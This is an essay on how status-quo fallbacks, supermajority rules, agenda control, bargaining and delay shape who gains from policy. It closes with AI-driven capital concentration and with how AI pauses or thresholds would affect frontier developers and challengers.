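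Bostrom and colleagues include "continuity" among the features of a good policy, so that institutions stay stable and neither kind of reshuffling becomes unnecessarily large. But how much people should want continuity depends on how bad they think such reshuffling is. They might object to it because of a theory of justice or because they expect to lose. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that the present distribution is fair.

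Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people with below-average holdings could expect to gain if everyone drew a name from an urn and took over that person's holdings. If A has 15 units and B has 7, each would have an even chance of getting either amount, for an average of 11, so B could expect to gain 4 units and A to lose 4. In a lottery for all 22 units in which A held 15 of 22 tickets, A could still expect 15 on average. They add that people who want to help the poor usually want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few poor people changed places with the rich.

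They give another limit on continuity in their example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, its developers expose her to that risk without her consent, so by ordinary standards of fairness she should get a share of the benefits if things go well. Her claim doesn't depend on what she or her family owned beforehand, and open share sales alone would do nothing to meet it.

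Leaving the rules alone might not produce continuity anyway. Income from capital has always been less equally distributed than wages, and AI that replaces workers could shift much of what people now earn in wages to the owners of capital. If A owned the machines that replaced B, A and B could go from 15 and 7 to 40 and 1 under the same property law. A government would have to change the rules to keep their shares near the old proportions.

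## Voting rules, agendas and inaction

Under Buchanan's rule, one owner can block a change to basic rights. Few legislatures go that far, but many require more than a bare majority for some decisions. This also favours the fallback, even when every vote counts equally. Letting one person decide what the others may vote on can have the same effect.

### Equal voters, unequal options

In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. As Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, explain them, the conditions are roughly these:

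- *Decisiveness:* the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- *Anonymity:* only the number of votes matters, not who cast them.
- *Neutrality:* the rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- *Positive responsiveness:* extra votes never hurt an option, and one changed vote breaks a tie.

Suppose the town council has nine members and needs six votes to replace its bylaw on pumping. Five vote to replace it and four to keep it, so it stays. If all nine switched sides, four would vote to replace it and five to keep it, and it would still stay. In Goodin and List's notation, neutrality requires f(−v) = −f(v), where v is the list of votes (1 for replacing the bylaw, −1 for keeping it) and f(v) is the result. Here both results are −1, so the rule violates neutrality. Four votes are enough to keep the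 bylaw, but five aren't enough to replace it. The rule still satisfies anonymity, because it doesn't matter which five councillors want the change.

Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* accepts that a three-fifths requirement for new spending favours not spending, but does not regard this as a flaw in itself. That is reasonable when people have grounds for preferring one mistake to another. Criminal juries need a large majority or unanimity to convict because most people think punishing the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty. Civil courts have no such reason to favour either side, so they decide on the balance of probabilities. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) suggests that people might also want to protect a constitution from amendments that lack overwhelming support. Goodin and List add that defenders of such a rule must justify the strength of the bias as well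 as its direction. A reason for requiring six votes out of nine, for example, may not justify requiring eight.

### Nine councillors and a water charge

Suppose the council charges for water from the reservoir. Its nine members have different ideal charges, $1, $2 and so on up to $9 a unit, and each prefers the option closest to their ideal. A charge is stable if no other charge can get enough votes to replace it.

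If five votes are enough to change the charge, only $5 is stable. The five councillors who want $5 or more would vote to raise a $4 charge, and the five who want $5 or less would vote to lower a $6 charge. If the council needs six votes, $4 becomes stable because only five members want to raise it. A charge of $3.90 is not stable, since the member who wants $4 would cast the sixth vote to raise it.

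| Votes needed | Stable charges | Most councillors who can want a higher charge and fail to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 | 4 |
| 6 | $4 to $6 | 5 |
| 7 | $3 to $7 | 6 |
| 8 | $2 to $8 | 7 |
| 9 | $1 to $9 | 8 |

Unanimity protects whatever charge is already in force, so it helps the farm, which pumps the most water, only if that charge is low. A charge of $1 stays in place even though eight councillors want a higher one, but a charge of $9 would also stay in place if eight wanted a lower one, and the farm would then pay the most.

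### Buchanan and Tullock on unanimity

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended unanimity as an ideal in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* discusses an oil pool whose many owners each drill without regard to the others. They could all gain by limiting drilling. But if a majority sets the quotas, it may give an owner with better equipment a quota that suits the other owners and costs him money. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a majority can impose costs on others just as a polluter can, and that only a unanimity rule protects everyone from this.

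A unanimity rule does not have to block every change that hurts somebody, because those who gain can pay those who lose. Buchanan and Tullock use the example of smoke from a factory chimney. Suppose the smoke costs 100 households $50 a year each, or $5,000 in total, and a filter would cost the factory $3,000 a year. If each household pays the factory $40 a year, the factory can install the filter and keep $1,000, and everyone is better off. If the filter cost $6,000 a year, the households could not offer enough, and Buchanan and Tullock would not count the smoke as a genuine external cost.

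The households pay in this example because the factory is allowed to smoke until everybody agrees otherwise. If the factory needed everybody's permission to smoke, it would buy the filter itself. The air would still be clean, and the households would be $4,000 a year better off. Under a unanimity rule, people can agree on a change they all prefer to the fallback, but the fallback determines who pays for it.

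Buchanan and Tullock did not recommend unanimity for ordinary legislation, because bargaining takes time and money. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, they argue that as a rule requires more votes, the harm a person can expect from other people's decisions falls, reaching zero at unanimity, while the cost of reaching agreement rises. Someone choosing a rule before knowing which side he will be on should want the rule that minimizes the sum of the two. He should favor requiring a sixth vote if it reduces his expected harm by $300 and adds $100 in bargaining costs, but not a ninth if it reduces that harm by $20 and adds $1,000 in costs.

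Brian Barry, a political philosopher, objected in 1965 that supporters of an existing arrangement often could not get the required supermajority for it either. On the council, for example, only one member in nine prefers the $1 charge that unanimity protects. Douglas Rae, a political scientist, went further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), arguing that no group can give everyone a right of consent. The factory will either smoke next year or not, so if its owner refuses the filter and one household refuses the smoke, one of them will have to live with what they rejected.

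These objections are strongest where bargaining is difficult. One household may refuse to pay its $40, hoping the others will cover it, and the owner may hold out for $4,999. If the talks fail, the households bear the smoke without having agreed to it. Buchanan and Tullock can count the failure as a decision-making cost, but it falls more heavily on the households, since the factory can keep smoking while the two sides argue.

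Goodin and List suggest removing the bias by requiring six votes for any option, including the existing one. Often no option will win, so they propose leaving such cases to courts or lower levels of government. They also prove that no rule can at once give minorities a veto, treat both options alike and avoid ties when one side has more votes. At the reservoir, the council would need to decide in advance who controls the pump during a tie, or the pump would keep running.

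### One person writes the proposal

Simple majority rule can also produce results far from what most voters want if one person controls the agenda. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied budget referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. They assumed that this official, whom they called the setter, wants as much spending as possible. If voters reject her budget, spending reverts to a fallback level that she does not control.

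Suppose spending can range from 0 to 100, and every voter minds overspending as much as underspending. The median voter, who has as many voters on one side of her as on the other, wants 50. If voters reject the proposed budget, spending falls back to 20, which is 30 below her ideal, so she will accept any budget from 20 to 80, which is 30 above it. The setter wants 100 but proposes 80, and it passes. If anyone else could put a rival budget on the ballot, 50 would beat 80.

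| Fallback | Setter's proposal | Result | Distance from the median voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | None | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | None | 90 | 40 |

With a fallback of 90, most voters would reject any increase, and the setter doesn't want a cut. She proposes nothing, and 90 stands.

A low fallback can therefore lead to high spending, which people who want to restrain a government might not expect. In the 1970s, some members of Congress wanted to review federal programmes from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this might help the agencies that ran popular programmes, because Congress would approve a generous budget rather than let the programmes close. Similarly, if the farm drafted the renewal of its lapsing licence and the council badly needed its crops, the farm might end up with more water than under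 a permanent licence.

The fallback matters less if the setter can keep making proposals. Suppose a setter with no vote divides $90 among three voters and herself, and the fallback is $30 for each voter. She offers the first two voters $31 each, gives the third nothing and keeps $28. This passes two to one and becomes the new fallback. She then offers the three voters $32, $0 and $1, which the first and third accept, and after that $0, $1 and $2, which the second and third accept, leaving her with $87. Voters who looked ahead would see the danger in accepting the first offer. But Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that in many settings, including division problems like this one, the setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point even when voters look ahead.

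### School budgets in Oregon and New York

Oregon was a good place to test Romer and Rosenthal's model because school districts there had different fallbacks, the amounts they could raise in local tax without a vote. These amounts depended largely on a figure from 1916, so even districts with similar schools could have very different fallbacks. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed budget votes in 111 districts in 1971. They estimated that a fallback below about $211 a student was too low to keep the schools open. Districts just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 4% to 25%, but the effect is in the direction the model predicts.

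The threat of closure was real, since schools in some Oregon districts had closed for several months after failed votes. But it also depended partly on ignorance, because voters seemed to take almost no account of state aid, which averaged about $229 a student and would have put nearly every district above the threshold. Other results fit the model less well. In the 42 districts where voters rejected the first proposal, officials cut the average budget by only about 1% before the second vote, and Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that officials had learned from the defeat.

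A later change in the law provides better evidence because it directly altered the fallback. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon districts that lost a vote could still spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

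Officials' power also seems to depend on the size of the district. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* found that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks to get more money than voters wanted between 1981 and 1986. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of 544 districts in New York State, large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Voters in a small town may find it easier to confront the superintendent or replace the school board, though the New York study does not establish that this explains the difference.

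### Issues that never reach a vote

When the fallback is 90 and the setter proposes nothing, researchers have no vote to study. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that their colleagues were overlooking this kind of power. Robert Dahl had recently studied New Haven, Connecticut, by asking who got their way in important public decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also exercise power when they keep a grievance from becoming a public issue. They later called the result a *nondecision*. If the farm's owner chairs the council and never puts the bylaw on the agenda, he can protect his 60 units without winning a vote. He may not even have to keep it off the agenda if the smallholders expect to lose and so never complain.

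Critics objected that this is hard to prove, because silence may also mean that people are content. Matthew Crenson tried to get round the problem in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing similar cities. East Chicago, Indiana, adopted controls on air pollution in 1949. Neighbouring Gary, also a polluted steel town, did so only in 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had mostly stayed out of the debate, and he argued that its reputation for power had been enough to discourage action. A comparison of two cities can't rule out other explanations, but it gives some idea of what Gary might have done without a dominant employer.

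### Old rules in new conditions

Even if nobody keeps an issue off the agenda, policy drift can change the effect of an old rule. Suppose the council set a $5 water charge years ago, and the charge each councillor wants rises with prices. At 3% inflation, $5 loses a fifth of its value in about seven and a half years. A council that needs five votes can correct this at any time. One that needs six can't act until the charge is worth less than $4 was at the start, and one that needs nine may have to wait 54 years, until it is worth less than $1 was. Meanwhile, the farm pays less in real terms every year, although the council never voted to cut the charge.

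Jacob Hacker argued in 2004 that drift can help opponents of a social policy who lack the votes to repeal it, because they need only block its updates. The US federal minimum wage, for example, rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 in July 2024. Consumer prices rose by about 46% over that period, so the minimum bought 32% less. In April 2014, 54 senators voted to take up a bill to raise it to $10.10 and 42 voted against, but ending debate required 60 votes, so the minority blocked it. The Republican-majority House might have rejected the bill anyway. Many states set higher minimums, so the drift mainly affected workers in the others.

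### Who gains from a veto

Supermajority rules can protect a minority, as their supporters often say, when a majority wants to take away its land or close its schools. But if existing law already harms the minority, these rules make that law harder to change. Southern senators filibustered anti-lynching bills that the House had passed, which protected the segregated South's white leaders from the national majority at the expense of the region's black citizens.

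A small group can lose bargaining power when a rule requires more votes. Suppose a council has two groups of three members and one group of two. If a measure needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the small group is as useful a partner as either of the others. If it needs six, the two larger groups can pass it together, but neither can pass it with the small group alone. The small group gains a veto only when a measure needs seven votes, and a veto can only preserve the status quo.

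Vetoes can also protect programmes for people with little money. In 2017, Republicans held 52 of the 100 US Senate seats and wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which had extended health insurance to millions of people. Because they lacked the 60 votes needed to end debate, they used a budget procedure that requires only a majority but limits what a bill may change. That July, the Senate rejected a scaled-down repeal by 51 votes to 49.

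Since 1975, benefits from Social Security, the federal pension programme, have risen automatically with prices, so pensioners keep their purchasing power if Congress does nothing, while workers on the federal minimum wage lose some of theirs. But Congress did not index the income levels above which pensioners have paid tax on those benefits since 1984. Fewer than a tenth of recipients paid the tax at first, and about half do now.

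## Bargaining and growth during a delay

Suppose the council tells the farm and the cannery to settle the water question between themselves. Voting rules and control of the agenda no longer matter. A delay can still change the terms, because each side's fallback, need for a deal and size of holdings may change while they talk.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how a bargain might depend on what each side would get without one. Suppose the farm and the cannery could earn 100 units of income a year between them by sharing the reservoir. Without a deal, the farm would earn 40 and the cannery 10, so a deal creates 50 extra. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over these fallbacks. If the farm gets *x*, that product is (*x* − 40)(90 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 65. The farm therefore gets 65 and the cannery 35, and each gains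 25.

Now suppose the farm buys a second pump during the talks and could earn 60 on its own. A deal then creates only 30 extra, and the split becomes 75 and 25. The pump gets the farm 10 more units even if the farm never runs it after the deal. Both sides may therefore waste money on equipment they want only for bargaining.

A delay shifts the settlement only if it changes the difference between the two fallbacks, because with 100 units to divide, the farm gets 50 plus half that difference. If both fallbacks rise by 10, to 50 and 20, the split is still 65 and 35. A delay could also help the cannery, for example if the cannery bought a strip of bank. The solution doesn't make either split fair, since the farm still gets 65 if it owes its position to a clerk's error.

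### Patience

In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides, A and B, take turns proposing a division, and each rejection delays agreement by a round. Each side has a *discount factor*, which measures how much it minds waiting. If A's is 0.95 and B's is 0.80, a unit in the next round is worth 0.95 units now to A and 0.80 to B.

Let *x* be A's share when A makes the proposal and *y* be A's share when B does. B will offer A just enough to stop A from waiting a round, so *y* = 0.95*x*. A will likewise offer B just enough to stop B from waiting, so 1 − *x* = 0.80(1 − *y*). Solving the two equations gives *x* = 0.20/0.24, so A gets about 83% when it proposes first and 79% when B does. If both had a discount factor of 0.95, the side that proposed first would get only about 51%, so patience matters much more here than going first.

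The two sides in this model settle in the first round because both can predict how the talks would go. A patient party can therefore gain from the possibility of delay, even though no delay occurs.

Wealthier people are often more patient. If a round lasts a year, discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80 roughly correspond to someone who can borrow at 5% and someone who has to pay 25%. Cobb could live on his savings through a long strike, while Ida would soon need money for bread. But a rich company with large debts due in March may be more impatient than a poor household with none, and a farmer with crops in the ground can't wait as long as the developer of an unbuilt housing estate.

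Real bargainers don't follow the model closely. In experiments that Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth published in 1989, players with various discount factors made each other offers over a few rounds. Most players who rejected an offer then proposed terms that would give them less money than they had just turned down. They apparently cared about how the other player treated them as well as about the money. Patience is probably an advantage in most negotiations, but a prediction of exactly 83% deserves little trust.

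### Unequal growth

Holdings can also grow at different rates during a delay. Suppose A holds 60 units and B holds 40. The table shows A's share of the total.

| Years of delay | A grows 10% a year, B 3% | A grows 3% a year, B 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 52% |
| 10 | 74% | 44% |
| 20 | 85% | 29% |

A is the incumbent in both columns. Its share rises when its holdings grow faster than B's and falls when they grow more slowly, regardless of how much it starts with. If A's holdings grow more slowly, a larger start only delays the point at which B overtakes it. In the second column, this happens after a little over six years.

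Growth depends on saving as well as on returns. If A earns 10% but spends seven-tenths of it, its holdings grow by only 3%.

In the first column, B's holdings grow from 40 units to 72, so B is better off after 20 years if it wants the money for food or medicine. But B's falling share matters if B has to bid against A for land, fund a rival political campaign, or bargain with A over the rules.

### Trammell and Patel on AI and capital

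Large holdings often grow more slowly as they get larger, because their owners run out of good uses for them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI could remove this limit. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). As they read him, the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality keeps growing from one generation to the next unless a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy taxation interrupts it.

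Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. Extra equipment adds little without more people to use it. Suppose owners have 100 units of capital and earn 10% on it. If they double their capital and the return falls to 4%, their income drops from 10 to 8, while wages rise because each worker has more equipment. If the return falls only to 8%, their income rises to 16. Economists call capital and labour *gross complements* if adding capital lowers its owners' share of all income, and *gross substitutes* if it raises that share. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy.

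Robots and AI that could do all the work would change this. Each new machine would stay useful without a worker to run it, and the share of income going to owners would approach 100%. Ownership is concentrated in a small group. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of household-held public stock, and the poorer half own 1%. Many families' main asset is a house, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain much less value from automation than shares in AI companies.

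If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, shares of wealth would be very unequal but would stop changing. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep pulling ahead, partly because small savers can't easily invest in private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. Today a founder who starts with little money can still overtake an old fortune, but that will happen less often once AI systems that somebody already owns do the founder's job. They conclude that nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save most and invest best for the long run. A rich family that spent its returns would fall behind, like A in the second column.

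Trammell and Patel predict that a few owners will end up with almost everything, but Piketty's claim was more modest. In Crooked Timber's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), he wrote that a return on capital above the economy's growth rate is not a problem in itself, but that a wider gap greatly amplifies inequality from other causes. In a talk in Amara's *New thoughts on capital in the twenty-first century*, he said that the gap tends to produce high but "not infinite" concentration.

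### Whether capital can grow without limit

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70%, but doubts that it will reach 100%. If some human work keeps its value, capital would have to grow forever for its share to reach 100%, which requires new machines to stay profitable however many already exist. Fast progress makes that harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, each new machine has to earn more than 33% a year. Once returns fall below that, savers stop adding to the stock of machines.

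This is a good reply to the claim that workers' share will fall to zero. It is less reassuring about inequality among owners, because patient owners could keep buying assets from impatient ones even if the total stopped growing.

People might also choose to spend their money on other people's work. Trammell considers this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He supposes that someone's wellbeing depends on machine-made goods, *K*, and on goods that people value partly because a human provides them, *L*, such as concerts:

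10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points of wellbeing and human-made ones only 1. Suppose *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows, and the price of each good depends on how much people value one more unit of it. The share of their money that people spend on human work still rises, from 9% when *K* is 1 to 33% when *K* is 4 and 93% when *K* is 8, because by then they have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want. In a thought experiment in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones imagines capital becoming as plentiful as air. It would then have no price, and its owners would earn nothing from it.

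Trammell still expects labour's share to fall, because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people spent it on new goods such as cars and smartphones. People's time is also limited, so someone may skip even a free concert if a machine offers better entertainment that evening.

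There is little evidence on this question. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind described an experiment with art prints. When only one copy existed, people valued a human-made print far more than an AI-made one. With 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the AI-made print was worth about as much as before. This suggests that people will pay for a connection with a particular person, but it doesn't show how much of an economy could be based on such connections. Imas said economists lack the data to answer that, and Trammell, in the same interview, called the effect of full automation on capital's share ambiguous.

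Other critics doubt that today's owners would still own the machines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that AI systems might be the best investors, so they could end up with most property if the law let them own it. If people lost control of AI, the law might not protect human owners at all. Hale's argument supports this objection. Cobb's title is valuable because the police guard his gate, and his fortune can compound for a century only if somebody guards it that long. Mowshowitz also asks why it would matter if others owned whole galaxies, provided that everyone had plenty. He accepts that it could matter because great wealth tends to become power.

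### What happens if governments tax capital later

Trammell and Patel propose a steep global tax on capital. They think full automation would shrink one obstacle to redistribution, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But capital would also become easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all her new investment in the other. If she earns 5% a year, it takes most of a decade for her to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one, but less than a year if she earns 100%. In Nash's terms, automation improves capital owners' fallback in any negotiation over the tax, so governments that wait for it may have to settle for less.

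Albrecht thinks a capital tax could hurt workers even if every country adopted it. Suppose savers insist on a 4% return after tax. With a 50% tax, machines have to earn 8% before tax, so people build fewer machines, which makes them scarce enough to earn that much. Each worker then has less equipment and earns a lower wage. This argument is strong while most people live on wages, but it gets weaker in the future that Trammell and Patel describe, where people earn little in wages.

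### Waiting for the other side to give in

Groups sometimes put off a decision even though the delay makes all of them poorer. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) explain why governments may let deficits and inflation run for years even when everyone agrees that taxes must rise. They compare this delay to a *war of attrition*, in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

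Suppose two groups must raise 90 units in taxes between them. The group that gives in will pay 60 and the other 30, so a group saves 30 units by outlasting the other. If another month of inflation costs a group 2 units, waiting is worthwhile as long as the other side has more than a 1 in 15 chance of giving in that month. A group that loses 6 units a month needs a chance above 1 in 5, so it will usually give in first.

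The delay requires an unequal split of the tax, because neither group would gain by waiting if they had to split it equally. It also requires that the groups not know how much waiting hurts each other. If they knew, the weaker group would see that it was going to lose and would give in at once. Rubinstein's bargainers settle immediately because they have this knowledge.

The model also predicts that if inflation hurts the poor most, they will end up paying most of the tax. France in the 1920s fits this prediction. In 1922 its finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Both the Conservatives and the Socialists opposed his plan. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, while the Socialists wanted a levy on capital and a more progressive income tax. Eighteen months of inaction followed, in which inflation rose sharply and investors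 moved money abroad. Raymond Poincaré stabilised the budget in 1926 with a programme much like his 1924 one. He raised indirect taxes and the income tax on the lower middle class, and cut tax rates for the richest.

Britain also had a large deficit after the First World War, but its Conservatives were strong enough to close it quickly, in a way that favoured their own supporters. A quick decision is therefore not always fairer to the weaker side, which avoids the losses from delay but may not bear a smaller share of the burden.

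Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the model on a large sample of rich and developing countries. Governments were more likely to cut large deficits or stop high inflation during a crisis, soon after an election, and when the ruling party had a large majority or the executive faced few constraints. This fits the model, because a strong government can overrule a group that would otherwise hold out. International Monetary Fund programmes had at best a weak effect, which the model can also explain, since a loan may make waiting easier for everyone.

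The result about crises is harder to interpret, because a country without a serious problem has nothing to stabilise. Earlier research that Alesina and colleagues review is also mixed. Drazen and Easterly found that the countries with the worst inflation later improved the most, but found no such pattern for budget deficits. Hamann and Prati found that countries with inflation above 40% did not become more likely to end it as time passed, although one side in a war of attrition should eventually give in. Many such countries link wages and prices to inflation, which makes inflation easier to live with and may prolong the contest. These tests mostly concern when governments act, while the evidence that the poor pay more comes mainly from cases like France.

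### Reforms that most people would gain from

Voters can also reject a reform that would benefit most of them, even if nobody is holding out for better terms. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed how in their 1991 article *Resistance to Reform*. Suppose a country with 100 workers is deciding whether to open to foreign trade.

| Workers | What they know before the vote | What the reform would do |
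|---|---|---|
| 40 exporters | They will gain. | Each gains 10. |
| 60 in protected industries | 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but nobody knows which. | 20 gain 10 each and 40 lose 8 each. |

The reform would benefit 60 workers and raise total income by 280. But a worker in a protected industry has a one-third chance of gaining 10 and a two-thirds chance of losing 8, for an average loss of 2. All 60 workers in protected industries therefore vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. They would vote this way even if they didn't fear change or dislike risk.

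If a dictator had opened the markets anyway, everyone would soon have learned who gained, and 60 workers would have voted to keep them open. Voters can repeal a bad reform they adopted by mistake once they find out who has lost, but they never find out who would have gained from a good reform they rejected.

The winners could promise to compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners paid 4 and each of the 40 losers received 6, a worker in a protected industry would gain about 0.7 on average and would have a reason to vote yes. But after the reform, the 60 winners would be a majority and could vote to stop paying. If the workers expect that, they will vote no.

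In laboratory voting games, Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui found that groups adopted reforms less often when some members did not know whether they would gain. Outside the laboratory, this effect is hard to separate from opposition by people who know they will lose.

Postponing the vote until workers know more may not help, because in this example they can learn who gains only from the reform itself. The government could learn more by opening one industry first, or by opening all of them for two years and then holding the vote.

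## AI pauses and delayed AI laws: effects on developers

An AI pause can hurt or protect incumbents, depending on what it stops. It can hurt them if it stops only frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, from training better ones, but protect them if it stops everyone from adding data centres or entering the market. When a legislature postpones an AI law, it delays only the rules and lets development continue.

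| Measure | Who must stop | Who keeps earning | Who can catch up | What gains value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on frontier training | Developers with the best models | Every company with a model on sale | Developers behind the frontier, until they reach it | Models slightly behind the best |
| Stop on new capacity or new entrants | Companies that still need a site, a power connection or a licence | Owners of running data centres | Companies with unused capacity | Connected sites and installed chips |
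| Delay of a law | Nobody | Every company, especially those the law would have covered | Anyone who can build quickly | Products that reach the market before the law applies |

### Amodei's claim that pacing helps challengers

In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei answered the charge that Anthropic wants rules that would shut out its competitors. He wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller ones an advantage. He cited SB 53, a California safety law that he said completely exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. This slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller companies must still report serious incidents if they train a large enough model. He said pacing would likewise slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", which would hurt the leading companies' business.

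The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) accuses Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself. It argues that Anthropic can afford independent tests and a large compliance staff, but a ten-person start-up can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar case against pacing AI development.

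WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) gathered objections from smaller developers. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would entrench the few labs with the most compute, capital and customers. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the leaders. He expected whoever had the strongest model at the start of a freeze to dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, thought rivals would have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

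Frosst and Bellamy discussed a freeze on the whole industry, whereas Amodei wants to slow only the leaders. Suppose a leader scores 160 on a capability index and a challenger scores 152. Both normally gain 2 points a month, so the challenger is four months behind.

| Policy | Leader after four months | Challenger after four months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 168 | 160 | 8 |
| Everyone stops | 160 | 152 | 8 |
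| Only the leader stops | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Only the leader stops, and half the challenger's progress came from copying it | 160 | 156 | 4 |

A pause that applies to every developer does not widen the gap between the leader and a challenger. It can still help the leader if the challenger was catching up, or if the challenger is losing money every month and needs a better model to attract customers. If only the leader pauses, the gap closes, but more slowly if the challenger has been training on the leader's outputs (distillation), because it has no newer models to learn from.

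Even if Amodei is right, the challenger can catch up with the leader but not overtake it during the pause, because once it reaches 160 it is also a frontier developer and has to stop. Meanwhile, the leader can buy chips and build data centres, unless the pause forbids that, and may regain its lead when the pause ends.

### How far behind the challengers are

The best-measured challengers are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, in April. Google had released a slightly better model five months earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, the same week as Kimi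 K2.6.

This lag doesn't measure how long a challenger would need to catch a leader that had stopped. Less than three months earlier, Moonshot's previous model had scored 148.2. At that rate, Moonshot would need about six and a half months to gain 8 points. The estimate is rough because the margin of error on each score is larger than the difference between the two scores.

The lag also depends on the test. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was about three months in October 2025, and a year later it was six to seven months in cyber security. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It concluded that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests can overstate the lag, because people often run them through outside hosting companies,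 which may serve a degraded version of an open model.

None of these figures suggests that open models were about to overtake the leaders in 2026, so a short freeze on all developers would probably have left the leaders in first place. But customers who want cheap, adequate code may switch to open models well before those models catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. This supports Amodei's claim that frontier-only pacing would lose his company business.

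Another worry is that challengers will fall behind regardless of what governments do. Training a frontier model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap, which favours companies with many customers. Those customers also supply data for the next model. Some economists conclude that the industry tends towards a single seller. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject that conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If those economists were right, a temporary pause would do little for challengers in the long run.

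### Thresholds and the cost of compliance

Whether safety rules entrench the leading developers depends largely on who has to follow them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes independent tests for models above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. The Washington Examiner's example of a ten-person start-up is a poor one, because a company that small is very unlikely to train such a model. The start-up could still lose something if it relies on a free open model and the government blocks it.

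The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, about a seventeenth of that, so the threshold would have exempted one of the strongest challengers. But Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25, is also below the threshold, so a company can reach the frontier with a model that such a threshold doesn't cover. The threshold is also fixed, while training runs grow. If Moonshot's runs grew fourfold each year, they would exceed the threshold in about two years, and a rule written for the leaders would then apply to a challenger without any new vote.

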